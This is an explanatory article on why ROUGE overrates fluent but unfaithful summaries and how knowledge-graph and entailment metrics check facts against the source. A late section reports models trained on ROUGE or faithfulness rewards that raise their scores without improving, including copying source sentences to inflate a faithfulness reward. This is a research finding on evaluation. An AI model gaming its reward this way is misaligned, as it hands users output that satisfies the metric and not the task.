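# Why ROUGE overrates fluent but unfaithful summaries, and how knowledge-graph metrics check facts instead

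## What do ROUGE, faithfulness and a knowledge graph mean?

Automatic summarisation is the use of a computer program to shorten a text while keeping its main content. The original text, which may be one document or several, is called the source. An extractive summary consists of sentences or phrases copied from the source, while an abstractive summary is one the program writes in new words. Most programs were extractive until neural networks became able to write whole sentences. In *Trust but Verify*, a survey of more than 40 studies, Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer (2025) explain that copying keeps the facts right almost by design but often reads badly, whereas abstractive models, especially large language models, write fluent text that sometimes departs from the source.

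Paying people to judge thousands of machine-written summaries is slow, so developers usually compare each one with a reference summary, which a person wrote for the same source. ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) is a family of scores that count the words and word sequences the two summaries share. The software dates from 2004 and is still the default. *References Matter* (2025), a study of how the choice of reference affects such scores, surveyed summarisation papers from three language-technology conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found that 79% used ROUGE. The next most common score, BERTScore, which compares words by numerical representations of their meaning, appeared in 44%.

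Counting words takes little computation, but it doesn't check facts, because a summary with the wrong name can share nearly every word with the reference. Knowledge-graph metrics instead break a summary into small statements about who did what, and look for each one in a graph of facts taken from the source, the reference summary or a trusted record.

### How ROUGE counts

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "on Monday" is a 2-gram, or bigram, and a single word is a unigram. ROUGE-N counts the n-grams that a summary shares with its reference and turns the count into three numbers:

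- precision = shared n-grams ÷ all n-grams in the summary
- recall = shared n-grams ÷ all n-grams in the reference summary
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision falls when the summary contains extra material, and recall falls when it leaves out material from the reference. F1 is high only when both are high. ROUGE-L replaces the n-gram count with the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. Precision is then that length divided by the number of words in the summary, and recall is the same length divided by the number of words in the reference. Current papers often report F1, as *Automatic Generation of Highlights for Academic Paper Via Prompt-based Learning* (2026) does for both kinds of ROUGE score.

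Suppose the reference summary of a source about a council vote is "The council approved the new bridge on Monday", and a program writes "On Monday the council approved a bridge." Both sentences are true to the source. The reference has eight words, the summary has seven, and they share six ("the" occurs twice in the reference but once in the summary, so it counts once). They also share three bigrams, "on Monday", "the council" and "council approved". Their longest common subsequence is "the council approved bridge".

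| Score | Shared | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 6 words | 6/7 = 0.86 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 0.80 |
| ROUGE-2 | 3 bigrams | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/7 = 0.43 | 0.46 |
| ROUGE-L | 4 words in order | 4/7 = 0.57 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 0.53 |

The summary has no errors, but its F1 ranges from 0.80 to 0.46 depending on the ROUGE variant. Its ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores differ only because it moves two words to the front of the sentence. Software settings also change the scores. Some versions strip word endings first, so that "approve" matches "approved", and when a source has several references, the program can use either the best match or the average.

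Human-written summaries also get low ROUGE scores when compared with one another. *References Matter* scored each human-written summary in three collections against the other human summaries of the same source, and the average ROUGE-L was between 25 and 29 out of 100. So a low ROUGE score is weak evidence that a summary is bad.

### What ROUGE was for

Chin-Yew Lin of the University of Southern California created the ROUGE package. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, started from the fact that everyone who summarises a text has their own idea of a good summary. Machine translation already had BLEU, an automatic score that compares a program's output with a human translation, and Lin wanted an equivalent for summaries.

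One of Lin's examples shows why ROUGE has several variants. If the reference is "police killed the gunman", the sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" tie on ROUGE-N, since each shares "police" and "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L recall is 3/4 for the first and 2/4 for the second, so the sentence that reverses who did the killing still gets half the maximum score. Lin also added ROUGE-W, which gives more weight to consecutive matches, and ROUGE-S, which counts pairs of words in the right order with any gap between them.

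To test whether ROUGE scores tracked human judgement, Lin used data from the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a yearly evaluation under a US defence research programme. From 2001 to 2003, between 15 and 21 systems a year summarised single documents or groups of documents in 10 to 400 words. DUC's human assessors had given each system a coverage score, which measured how much of a human summary's content the system's summaries contained on average. Lin computed 17 versions of ROUGE for the systems and measured the Pearson correlation of each with coverage. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, and a correlation near 0 means that they have little or no linear relationship.

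ROUGE did well on short, simple tasks, but its results were mixed elsewhere. On 100-word summaries of single documents, with one reference each, ROUGE-2 correlated with coverage at 0.84 on the 2001 data and 0.99 on the 2002 data. On 100-word summaries of several documents, ROUGE-1's correlation was only 0.48, 0.66 and 0.58 in the three years. It rose to 0.86, 0.77 and 0.71 when Lin reduced words to their stems and dropped very common ones such as "the". Using more references generally improved the correlation.

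Coverage was a sensible target in 2004, but a narrow one. A system got credit for including content from the human summary, and it kept that credit even if it added a false sentence. Most programs of the period copied sentences from their sources, so invented facts were probably a minor worry. Lin's suggestions for further work dealt with synonyms, paraphrase and sentence structure, not truth.

### Faithful and factual

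Abstractive models made it more urgent to check whether summaries are true, and *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) supplied much of the vocabulary for doing so. A summary is faithful if the source supports everything in it. It is factual if everything in it is true in the world, whether or not the source contains it. A hallucination is any part of a summary that the source does not support. It is intrinsic if it misrepresents material in the source, for instance by attributing one person's job to another, and extrinsic if it adds something the source neither states nor implies.

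An invented news item shows how these come apart:

> The city museum in Port Ellery reopened on Tuesday after repairs that cost 3 million euros. Its director, Ida Holm, thanked the architect, Per Dahl.

Suppose the reporter misread the bill, which was actually 5 million. Suppose also that the museum dates from 1905, which the article doesn't mention, and that no mayor attended the reopening.

| Sentence in a summary | Compared with the source | In the world |
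|---|---|---|
| The museum reopened on Tuesday. | faithful | true |
| The repairs cost 3 million euros. | faithful | false |
| Per Dahl, the director, thanked Ida Holm. | intrinsic hallucination | false |
| The repairs cost 5 million euros. | intrinsic hallucination | true |
| The museum dates from 1905. | extrinsic hallucination | true |
| The mayor cut the ribbon. | extrinsic hallucination | false |

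Researchers disagree about how to treat additions that are true. Maynez and colleagues accept a hallucination if it is factual and improves the summary, but they acknowledge that the field has no consensus on this. The term "faithful" is also somewhat loose. Lamsiyah and colleagues define a faithful summary as one that adds, omits and contradicts nothing. Taken literally, this would make every summary unfaithful, because all summaries omit something, so it is clearer to treat missing content as a separate fault.

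The frequency of hallucinations depends heavily on the model and the material. Maynez and colleagues had annotators read 500 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries by four neural models, all from 2020 or earlier and small by present standards. Between 73% and 79% of the machine summaries contained a hallucination, usually an extrinsic one, and for the best model over 90% of the hallucinations were false. Of the human-written references, 77% also contained something that the article did not support. These references were the articles' original opening sentences, written by journalists who knew things that the rest of the article left out.

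Later models seem much more faithful. In *References Matter*, three raters scored how consistent summaries of 48 texts in 12 genres were with their sources, on a scale from 1 to 5. Four language models from 2024 averaged between 4.1 and 4.6, and the human writers averaged 4.5. The BBC study used different texts and a different scale, so we can't tell from these figures how much models have improved.

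### From sentences to a graph

A triple is one fact in the form subject, relation, object. The subject and object are usually entities, meaning people, places, organisations, dates, numbers or other things that have a name in the text. A knowledge graph is a set of triples, with the entities as nodes and the relations as labelled links between them. The two sentences about the museum yield roughly these:

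- (city museum, located in, Port Ellery)
- (city museum, reopened on, Tuesday)
- (city museum, underwent, repairs)
- (repairs, cost, 3 million euros)
- (Ida Holm, director of, city museum)
- (Ida Holm, thanked, Per Dahl)
- (Per Dahl, architect of, repairs)

If we drew the graph, the museum would be in the middle, with arrows to Port Ellery, Tuesday and the repairs. Another arrow would go from the repairs to the 3 million euros. Ida Holm would have arrows to the museum and Per Dahl, and an arrow from Dahl to the repairs would close a loop.

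Building even this tiny graph requires judgement. The article calls Dahl only "the architect", and a stricter reader would not assume that he designed the repairs. The graph also omits the word "after", so it doesn't record that the repairs came before the reopening. But it is good at distinguishing who has which role. Both names in "Per Dahl, the director, thanked Ida Holm" are in the graph, but the triples (Per Dahl, director of, city museum) and (Per Dahl, thanked, Ida Holm) are not.

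### What to compare the summary with

A knowledge-graph metric extracts a graph from the summary and compares it with a second graph. The choice of second graph determines what the score measures.

The source graph, which holds the triples extracted from the source, is the natural choice for measuring faithfulness. The share of the summary's triples that also occur in this graph is a precision score that counts facts instead of n-grams. Recall is of little use here because a good summary leaves out most of the source. For the museum article, such a metric should accept the 3 million euros and reject the year 1905. Both results would be correct, even though the first figure is false and the second is true, because faithfulness depends only on whether the source supports a claim.

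A reference graph is built from the human-written summary. Comparing the machine summary with it shows whether the program picked the same facts as a person, which is closer to what Lin wanted from ROUGE. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) did something similar by hand in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*. They split each reference into short statements of a single fact, between ten and eleven on average, and crowd workers marked the ones that a reader could infer from the machine summary. For one football report, the workers found 7 of the 13 facts, including that Bayern Munich beat Porto and that the score was 6–1. The machine summary also gave the stadium's name and the goalscorer's age, but the procedure did not check these because they were not in the reference.

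That is the weakness of recall against a reference. Precision against a reference has the opposite weakness, because it counts a correct detail as an error if the human writer left it out. And if references are like the BBC's opening sentences, a program can get credit for a fact that the source doesn't support.

A gold graph is one that researchers take as correct. It is either the data from which the program wrote its text, such as a table of match results, or a set of triples that people annotated. Using a gold graph avoids one round of extraction errors, but few ordinary documents come with one. The graph is also correct only relative to its source, so annotators who worked from the museum article would include the 3 million euros.

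### How researchers test a metric

Meta-evaluation means testing a metric, usually against human ratings. People rate a set of summaries, the metric scores the same set, and researchers check how far the two rankings agree. Rank correlation measures this agreement on a scale from −1 to 1. One common version is Kendall's tau, which Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) explain in terms of pairs in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*. If there are no ties, tau is the number of pairs that the metric and the people put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose people prefer A to B and B to C, while the metric ranks them A, C, B. The rankings agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

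The ranking can be of whole systems or of single summaries, and *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) gives a correlation formula for each. For a system-level correlation, researchers average each system's metric scores and human ratings over all the sources, then correlate the two lists of averages. For a summary-level correlation, they correlate the scores and ratings of the different systems' summaries of one source, repeat this for every source, and average the results. The system level matters to someone choosing which program to buy, and the summary level to someone deciding which of several summaries of an article to trust. A metric can do well at the system level and poorly at the summary level, because its mistakes on single summaries can average out. Lin's correlations with the DUC scores were all at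 the system level.

Papers use the term "summary-level" in different ways. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) reserves it for a calculation that puts the summaries of all sources into one list, which is better described as a pooled correlation. The choice of calculation can change how metrics rank. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, ranked 32 metrics by 12 correlation measures. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings, no two measures ranked the metrics identically, and changing how the scores were grouped made more difference than changing the coefficient.

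System-level correlations are also computed from few data points. SummEval has human ratings for 16 systems on 100 articles. On that data, Deutsch and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of −0.09 to 0.84 for the tau between ROUGE-2 and human ratings of relevance, so the correlation could be anywhere from useless to excellent. Computing the automatic scores on all 11,490 test articles, instead of only the 100 with ratings, roughly halved the width of such intervals.

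## How can a summary with false facts score well on ROUGE?

The table gives F1 scores for correct and incorrect summaries, each compared with a single reference without stripping word endings.

| Reference | Summary | Correct? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the firm was founded in 1963 | the firm was founded in 1961 | no | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| the firm was founded in 1963 | the firm was established in 1963 | yes | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
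| the firm was founded in 1963 | its founding year is 1963 | yes | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| the company sued the bank | the bank sued the company | no | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| the company sued the bank | the bank was sued by the company | yes | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| I am not writing my paper in Vancouver | I am writing my paper in Vancouver | no | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

### Every word counts the same

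Suppose a summary copies a reference of m words but replaces one word with a wrong one that the reference doesn't contain. The summary matches m − 1 of the m words, so the error lowers ROUGE-1 by 1/m. Each text has m − 1 bigrams, and a word in the middle forms one with each neighbor, so an error there lowers ROUGE-2 by 2/(m − 1). An error in the first or last word affects only one bigram and lowers ROUGE-2 by half as much. Precision, recall and F1 are equal because the two texts have the same length.

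ROUGE does not account for a word's importance. Changing 1963 to 1961 makes the first sentence false, while changing "founded" to "established" does no harm, yet each change lowers ROUGE-1 by 1/6. The harmless change lowers ROUGE-2 twice as much, because "founded" is in the middle of the sentence and belongs to two bigrams, while the year is at the end and belongs to only one.

An error also lowers the score less as summaries get longer. The average reference summary in the CNN/Daily Mail collection of news articles has 53 words, according to *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017). At that length, one wrong name lowers the score of an otherwise perfect summary by 1.9 points out of 100 on ROUGE-1 and at most 3.8 on ROUGE-2. Real summaries are far from a perfect match, so a program could put a wrong name in every one and make up the loss on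 ROUGE-1 by matching one more word of the reference elsewhere.

Negation is the worst case because one short word reverses a sentence's meaning. The pair about Vancouver comes from *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020), which points out that the two sentences share nearly all their words and bigrams. Some evaluations remove very common words before counting, usually including "not", and without it the two sentences would both score 1.0.

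*Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary* (Zhang, Merck and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a chest X-ray. The radiologist's summary reports a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) and fluid around both lungs. A summary that denies the pneumothorax but otherwise stays close to the radiologist's wording scores 0.77 on ROUGE-L, while a correct summary with a few extra words scores 0.44. Counting the words in the sentences as printed gives a narrower gap, 0.80 against 0.63, but the false summary, which could harm the patient, still scores higher.

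### Word order barely counts

ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so "the bank sued the company" gets full marks against the reference "the company sued the bank". ROUGE-2 compares only pairs of neighbouring words, and three of the four bigrams, "the company", "sued the" and "the bank", appear in both sentences. ROUGE-L penalises the swap most, because the longest common subsequence, "the sued the", contains only three of the five words. But the correct passive version, "the bank was sued by the company", has a lower F1 score than the false sentence on all three measures.

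In a longer text, swapping two names barely lowers the ROUGE scores, even though the summary may now name the victim as the attacker. If a 53-word summary swaps two names and otherwise repeats the reference, its ROUGE-1 is still 1.0. Its ROUGE-2 is at least 0.92, since the swap breaks at most four of the 52 bigrams, and its ROUGE-L is about 0.96.

### The source plays no part

If a summary of n words shares M words with a reference of m words, its ROUGE-1 F1 is 2M/(m + n). The formula doesn't use the source, so a statement that isn't in the reference lowers the score by making the summary longer, by the same amount whether or not the source supports it.

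*Faithful to the Original* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2017) includes an example. In the source sentence, the return home of Bosnian Muslim refugees is postponed after the UN refugee agency leaves a joint scheme. The reference summary is the headline "repatriation of bosnian moslems postponed". A neural system wrote "bosnian moslems postponed after unher pulled out of bosnia", where "unher" is a garbled form of the agency's name. This falsely claims that the refugees did the postponing and that the agency left the country. The nine-word summary shares four words with the five-word headline, so its ROUGE-1 score is 2 × 4 / (5 + 9), or 0.57. Replacing "bosnia" with "scheme" would correct the second claim but would not change the score. Cao and colleagues found made-up facts in nearly 30% of such a system's outputs.

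Maynez and colleagues show what this looks like across several systems. Their example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. Five neural models summarised it in one sentence each, with these scores out of 100:

| Errors in the summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 40.0 | 51.9 |
| Calls Goldsmith a former mayoral candidate | 50.0 | 26.7 | 37.5 |
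| Invents "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" and says he has been elected mayor | 45.7 | 6.1 | 28.6 |
| Invents a "Zac Goldwin" who wants to be Labour's candidate | 42.4 | 25.8 | 36.4 |
| Calls the Labour politician Sadiq Khan a former mayor | 35.3 | 12.5 | 23.5 |

The summary about Nigel Goldsmith gets his first name, his party and the result wrong. It still has a ROUGE-1 of 45.7, well above the best of these models' average of 38.4 over 500 articles. Its ROUGE-2 of 6.1 is poor, so the high ROUGE-1 score comes from matching scattered single words, not phrases.

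But the most faithful of the five summaries scores highest on every measure, so anyone choosing among them by ROUGE would choose correctly. The problem is undeserved credit. Someone who had only the Nigel Goldsmith summary and its ROUGE-1 score would have no reason to suspect it. The order of the lower-scoring summaries is harder to defend. The summary about Khan scores ten points lower on ROUGE-1 than the one about Nigel Goldsmith, even though it has fewer false claims. It is also about the wrong politician, however, so a low score isn't unreasonable.

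### When the reference goes beyond the source

The reference gives the election year as 2016, but the article about Goldsmith doesn't. The model that invented "Zac Goldwin" also wrote "2016" and got credit for it. The most faithful summary left the year out and so lost a little recall. The year happens to be correct, but ROUGE would give the same credit for matching a journalist's mistake in the reference.

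This happens often with the BBC articles, where most reference summaries contain something that the article doesn't support. Wang and colleagues noticed that people's first names often appear in the reference but not in the article. To match such a reference, a program has to guess a name that isn't in the article. A correct guess raises its score, and a wrong one lowers it very little, since leaving the name out would also have missed the match.

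Ordinary training pushes models in the same direction. Developers usually train a summariser to give a high probability to each word of the human-written references. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) observe in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that this method treats making up a fact and choosing a different synonym as the same sort of error, and leads models to imitate bad references along with good ones. A model trained this way on the BBC data learns to include unsupported details, and ROUGE then compares its summaries with references that also contain such details.

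### Faithful rewording loses points

"Its founding year is 1963" gives the right year but has a ROUGE-1 of only 0.18, because "1963" is the only word it shares with the reference. If the software strips word endings, "founding" matches "founded" and the score doubles to 0.36, which is still less than half the score of the sentence with the wrong year. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) has a similar example, in which a correct summary scores lower on ROUGE than another because it uses synonyms.

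ROUGE scores are used to compare programs, so one that keeps close to the usual phrasing but gets a date wrong can beat one that gets everything right in its own words. Wang and colleagues call a single reference "woefully inadequate" for a task with so many acceptable answers, but many collections have only one because references are expensive.

Adding more references solves only part of the problem. Suppose an evaluator adds "its founding year is 1963" as a second reference and counts the better of the two matches. The faithful rewording's score then rises from 0.18 to 1.0. The sentence with 1961 stays at 0.83 because its best match is still the first reference. Under this rule, extra references can never lower a false summary's score.

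### Shared topic and shared information

Invented sentences show that ROUGE can give credit for the wrong things, but not how much of its score normally comes from them. Deutsch and Roth (2021), in *Understanding the Extent to which Content Quality Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, tried to measure this. They distinguish between sharing information with a reference and sharing only its topic. If the reference is "Federer beat Nadal yesterday", then "Nadal lost to Federer" has some of the same information, while "Federer and Nadal's match was close" is merely about the same thing. ROUGE-1 puts the first summary ahead, at 0.50 to 0.36. ROUGE-L puts the second ahead, at 0.36 to 0.25, because it happens to mention the players in the same order as the reference. (These figures count "Nadal's" as "Nadal" and "s".)

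Deutsch and Roth used data from the Text Analysis Conference (TAC), the successor to DUC. In 2008, 58 systems summarised 48 groups of about ten articles, and each group had four human-written references. Experts had already labelled the phrases in all the summaries, giving phrases that expressed the same information the same label. Deutsch and Roth checked whether each word that ROUGE-1 matched between a machine summary and its references was in phrases with the same label in both texts.

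Deutsch and Roth found that, on average, only 25% of the words ROUGE matched between a summary and its reference expressed the same information in both. The share was below a quarter for about half of the summaries and above a half for only 4%. Where ROUGE could have paired a word in more than one way, they chose the pairing that gave the highest share, so 25% is an upper bound. The share was 15% for BERTScore, which pairs words by similarity of meaning, so matching words more loosely evidently does not make a metric compare facts.

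In a second analysis, Deutsch and Roth used grammar instead of expert labels, with software identifying each word's part of speech and grammatical role. They treated matching nouns, verbs, names and similar keywords as signs of a shared topic. They counted a match as information only if a verb matched together with its subject, its object or both. They also ran this analysis on CNN/Daily Mail summaries by two neural models, from 2017 and 2019.

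| Share of ROUGE-1 from matches of each kind | TAC 2008 | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| Very common words, such as "the" | 54.6% | 48.4% |
| Information | 2.2% | 6.7% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because the kinds overlap. In a matching phrase such as "the trampoline", "the" is both a common word and part of a topic phrase. The figures for information are probably too low. "Reese ran" and "Reese sprinted" mean nearly the same, but the match on "Reese" doesn't count because the verbs differ. Descriptions such as "the Turkish journalist" aren't counted either, because they state a fact without a verb. Deutsch and Roth acknowledge this omission but doubt that including such descriptions would change the result much. The expert labels give a figure that is still small, 25%, but seems the better estimate.

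ROUGE ranked systems well in early tests, but on the TAC 2008 data, systems could be ranked almost as well by their topics alone. Deutsch and Roth recomputed ROUGE on that data using only noun phrases, which identify a summary's topics but reveal very little about what happened. The system-level correlation with human ratings of the summaries was 0.79, compared with 0.80 for ordinary ROUGE. A summary with a wrong date or a reversed relation is normally still on topic, so it keeps most of its score.

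### What fluency contributes

ROUGE doesn't measure fluency, although researchers have sometimes treated ROUGE-L as if it did. Cao and colleagues write that it "is supposed to be linked to readability", and Maynez and colleagues report it "for fluency". Lin had argued that matching words in sequence captures sentence structure, but it does so only partly. The ungrammatical sentence "The firm was was in 1963" has a ROUGE-L of 0.83 against the first reference, the same as the fluent sentence with the wrong year.

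Fluency hides the error from the reader. People can see that a garbled summary is unreliable, but a false sentence like "the firm was founded in 1961" looks normal. Fluency may also raise the score indirectly, since a model that has learned the stock phrases of news or medicine will often produce phrases that also appear in the reference.

The X-ray study found that a model's summaries can become more correct while becoming less fluent. Zhang and colleagues first trained a neural model in the ordinary way. It wrote "no significant interval change" (little had changed since the last scan) in 34% of its summaries, compared with 17% of those written by radiologists. The researchers then trained the model further, rewarding it for matching both the wording and the medical findings of the reference summaries. Two radiologists compared the old and new models' summaries of 50 reports. They judged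 the new model's summary more correct in 31% of comparisons and less correct in 14%. They judged it more fluent in only 7% and less fluent in 33%, and rated the rest as ties.

### Training and selecting for ROUGE

Since the 2010s, developers have also trained models directly on ROUGE, using reinforcement learning. The model writes a whole summary, software scores it, and training makes the words of high-scoring summaries more likely. Paulus and colleagues trained the same network on CNN/Daily Mail articles in three ways. Training on ROUGE alone gave the highest ROUGE-1, 41.2, compared with 38.3 for ordinary training and 39.9 for a mixture of the two. Human readers found the ROUGE-only summaries the least readable. Paulus and colleagues warned that optimizing for such a score can raise it without making summaries more readable or relevant.

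*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) later found the same pattern. Training on ROUGE-L raised ROUGE scores but lowered scores based on answering questions from the summary. The summaries often began sensibly but then became nonsensical.

Researchers also tried replacing ROUGE with a score learned from human ratings. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) examined 2,500 summaries and found that ROUGE scores barely distinguished the ones people liked from the rest, even though ROUGE ranks whole systems well. Models trained on a learned score got higher human ratings. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI generated up to 2,048 candidate summaries of a Reddit post and kept the one with the best score. When they selected by ROUGE, quality as judged by people peaked with fewer candidates and at a lower level than when they selected by a model trained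 on human preferences.

These experiments measured overall quality, which mixes truth with readability and coverage. A more recent paper, *Beyond Overlap Metrics* (Mei, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), reports faithfulness separately. The researchers trained versions of Qwen3, an open-weight language model, to summarise chat conversations. They rewarded one version for ROUGE, BERTScore and suitable length, and another for all of these plus following a set of principles that included coverage and faithfulness. A separate program then estimated what share of each summary's claims the conversation supported.

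| Mode | Rewards | ROUGE-1 | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning first | ROUGE, BERTScore, length | 48.9 | 67% |
| Without reasoning first | the same plus principles | 47.4 | 80% |
| With reasoning first | ROUGE, BERTScore, length | 50.8 | 69% |
| With reasoning first | the same plus principles | 49.8 | 84% |

In both modes, someone choosing by ROUGE would pick the less faithful model. The size of the gain is less certain, because an automatic detector checked the summaries. It scored the human-written references at only 75%, so either the model had become more faithful than the human writers or the detector favours the model's style.

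Maynez and colleagues found a similar trade-off without any new training. For each BBC article, they used an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, to choose the best-supported summary from four models' outputs. This raised the share of faithful summaries to 31.5%, from 26.9% for the model with the highest ROUGE. ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9, partly because the other three models had lower ROUGE scores.

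However, training on ROUGE doesn't always make facts worse. When Zhang and colleagues added a ROUGE reward to the ordinary training of their X-ray model, an automatic score for correct medical findings rose from 55.9 to 63.2 on data from one hospital and from 69.3 to 73.3 on data from another, which surprised them. This is probably because X-ray summaries are short and list a small set of findings, so a model can't match many of the words without also getting many of the findings. The score also favors ROUGE training because, like ROUGE, it compares the summary with the reference and not with the full report.

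A reward for the findings alone did better still, at 65.9 and 75.4, but led to lower ROUGE scores than the ROUGE reward did. But *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) shows that models can raise a faithfulness reward by copying sentences from the source instead of writing better-supported ones.

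## How closely does ROUGE follow human judgements of faithfulness?

ROUGE is a poor guide to whether an individual summary is faithful. It is better at ranking systems, at least when they copy a lot from their sources. Most of the evidence comes from news summaries by models from 2020 or earlier, and newer models word their summaries differently and make fewer mistakes.

### Single summaries

In the BBC study by Maynez and colleagues, three trained annotators checked the four neural models' summaries and the references against the articles. They marked any words the article didn't support, and a summary counted as hallucinated only if all three marked at least one word in common. Even by this strict rule, about three quarters of the machine summaries, and a similar share of the references, contained unsupported content.

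Unfaithful references alone limit how well ROUGE can measure faithfulness. A program that reproduced every reference word for word would score a perfect 100, but only 23.1% of its summaries would be faithful, a lower share than two of the four real systems achieved.

Maynez and colleagues then used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely several automatic scores matched the annotators' judgements. For faithfulness, the correlation was 0.20 for ROUGE-1 and 0.16 for both ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. BERTScore did no better, at 0.19, while an entailment model reached 0.43. All the scores correlated less with whether summaries were factually true, at about 0.1 for ROUGE and 0.26 for the entailment model.

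If both sets of scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.20 means that when we pick two summaries at random, the one with the higher ROUGE-1 score will be the more faithful about 57% of the time. Choosing by coin toss would be right 50% of the time, and choosing by the entailment model's score about 65%.

In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) tested ROUGE on two collections. Crowd workers judged every sentence of 1,250 summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles and 1,000 summaries from XSum, a collection of BBC articles. They found errors in 43% of the CNN/Daily Mail summaries and 92% of the XSum ones.

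Such data can easily produce a misleadingly high correlation. A metric that gave every CNN/Daily Mail summary 60 points and every XSum summary 20 would be useless for comparing summaries within either collection. On the pooled data, though, it would correlate with faithfulness at about 0.5, simply because XSum has more errors. Pagnoni and colleagues therefore used partial correlations, which remove the average differences between collections and between systems. That left Pearson correlations of 0.14 for ROUGE-1, 0.12 for ROUGE-2 and 0.13 for ROUGE-L. The other metrics they tried also correlated weakly with faithfulness. The highest Pearson correlation was 0.27, for a version of BERTScore that compares the summary with the source.

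ROUGE did slightly better on XSum than on CNN/Daily Mail, probably because the summaries contained different types of error. XSum summaries mostly went wrong by adding material that wasn't in the article. Invented words are unlikely to appear in the reference, so they tend to lower the score. The most common errors in the CNN/Daily Mail summaries were wrong entities and pronouns that referred to the wrong person or to nobody, and a summary can make these mistakes using only words from the reference. When Pagnoni and colleagues analysed the error types separately, ROUGE-L was best at detecting unsupported content, but its correlation was negative for errors about who did what, when or where.

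Not every study is so discouraging. Goodrich and colleagues (2019) found higher correlations for ROUGE on summaries of Wikipedia articles.

### Scoring against the source instead

ROUGE normally compares a summary with a reference and ignores the source, so an obvious remedy is to count the words the summary shares with its source instead. In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) tried this on human-written summaries after inserting one, two or three errors into each.

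| XSum summary | ROUGE-1 against the article |
|---|---|
| Correct | 10.61 |
| With three wrong entities | 10.33 |
| With three errors of other kinds | 10.92 |
| Taken from a different article | 5.44 |

Three wrong entities lowered the score by only 0.28 points, about 5% of the gap between a correct summary and an unrelated one. Other kinds of errors, such as changing "increased" to "decreased", raised the score. ROUGE-2 did fall, but only from 2.56 to 2.52 for these other errors.

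Gabriel and colleagues report a correlation of −1.00 between the number of entity errors and ROUGE-1, but it comes from only three average scores (10.49, 10.40 and 10.33), which happen to lie on a nearly straight line. Correlation measures how regularly the score falls as errors increase, regardless of the size of the fall. Here ROUGE-1 falls by only 0.16 points, which is too little to help anyone judge a single summary.

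The researchers also annotated errors in real output from T5, a language model from 2019, using 250 summaries from XSum and 250 from SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations. A useful metric's score should fall as errors increase, so the correlation between them should be negative. On XSum, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L each had a correlation of 0.07, which is in the wrong direction, and ROUGE-2 had −0.10. On SAMSum, all three were between −0.03 and 0.01. With so few summaries, none of these correlations was statistically distinguishable from zero.

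### Whole systems

ROUGE looks much better in *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a collection of rated CNN/Daily Mail summaries. Three experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 for consistency, meaning how well its statements follow from the source. The researchers used Kendall's tau to calculate system-level correlations between these ratings and ROUGE. They had eleven reference summaries per article, far more than usual.

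Tau was 0.53 for ROUGE-1, 0.59 for ROUGE-2 and 0.71 for ROUGE-3, but only 0.15 for ROUGE-L. Adding 1 to tau and dividing by 2 gives the share of pairs of systems that a metric orders correctly, which is about 85% for ROUGE-3, 76% for ROUGE-1 and 57% for ROUGE-L.

The studies in the table use different correlation coefficients, so only large differences between their results mean much. The signs for Gabriel and colleagues are reversed so that a positive figure is always good.

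| Study | Collection | Comparison | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | XSum | single summaries | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Pagnoni and colleagues | XSum | single summaries, adjusted for system | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Pagnoni and colleagues | CNN/Daily Mail | single summaries, adjusted for system | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Gabriel and colleagues | XSum | single summaries | −0.07 | 0.10 | −0.07 |
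| Gabriel and colleagues | SAMSum | single summaries | −0.01 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Fabbri and colleagues | CNN/Daily Mail | whole systems | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.15 |

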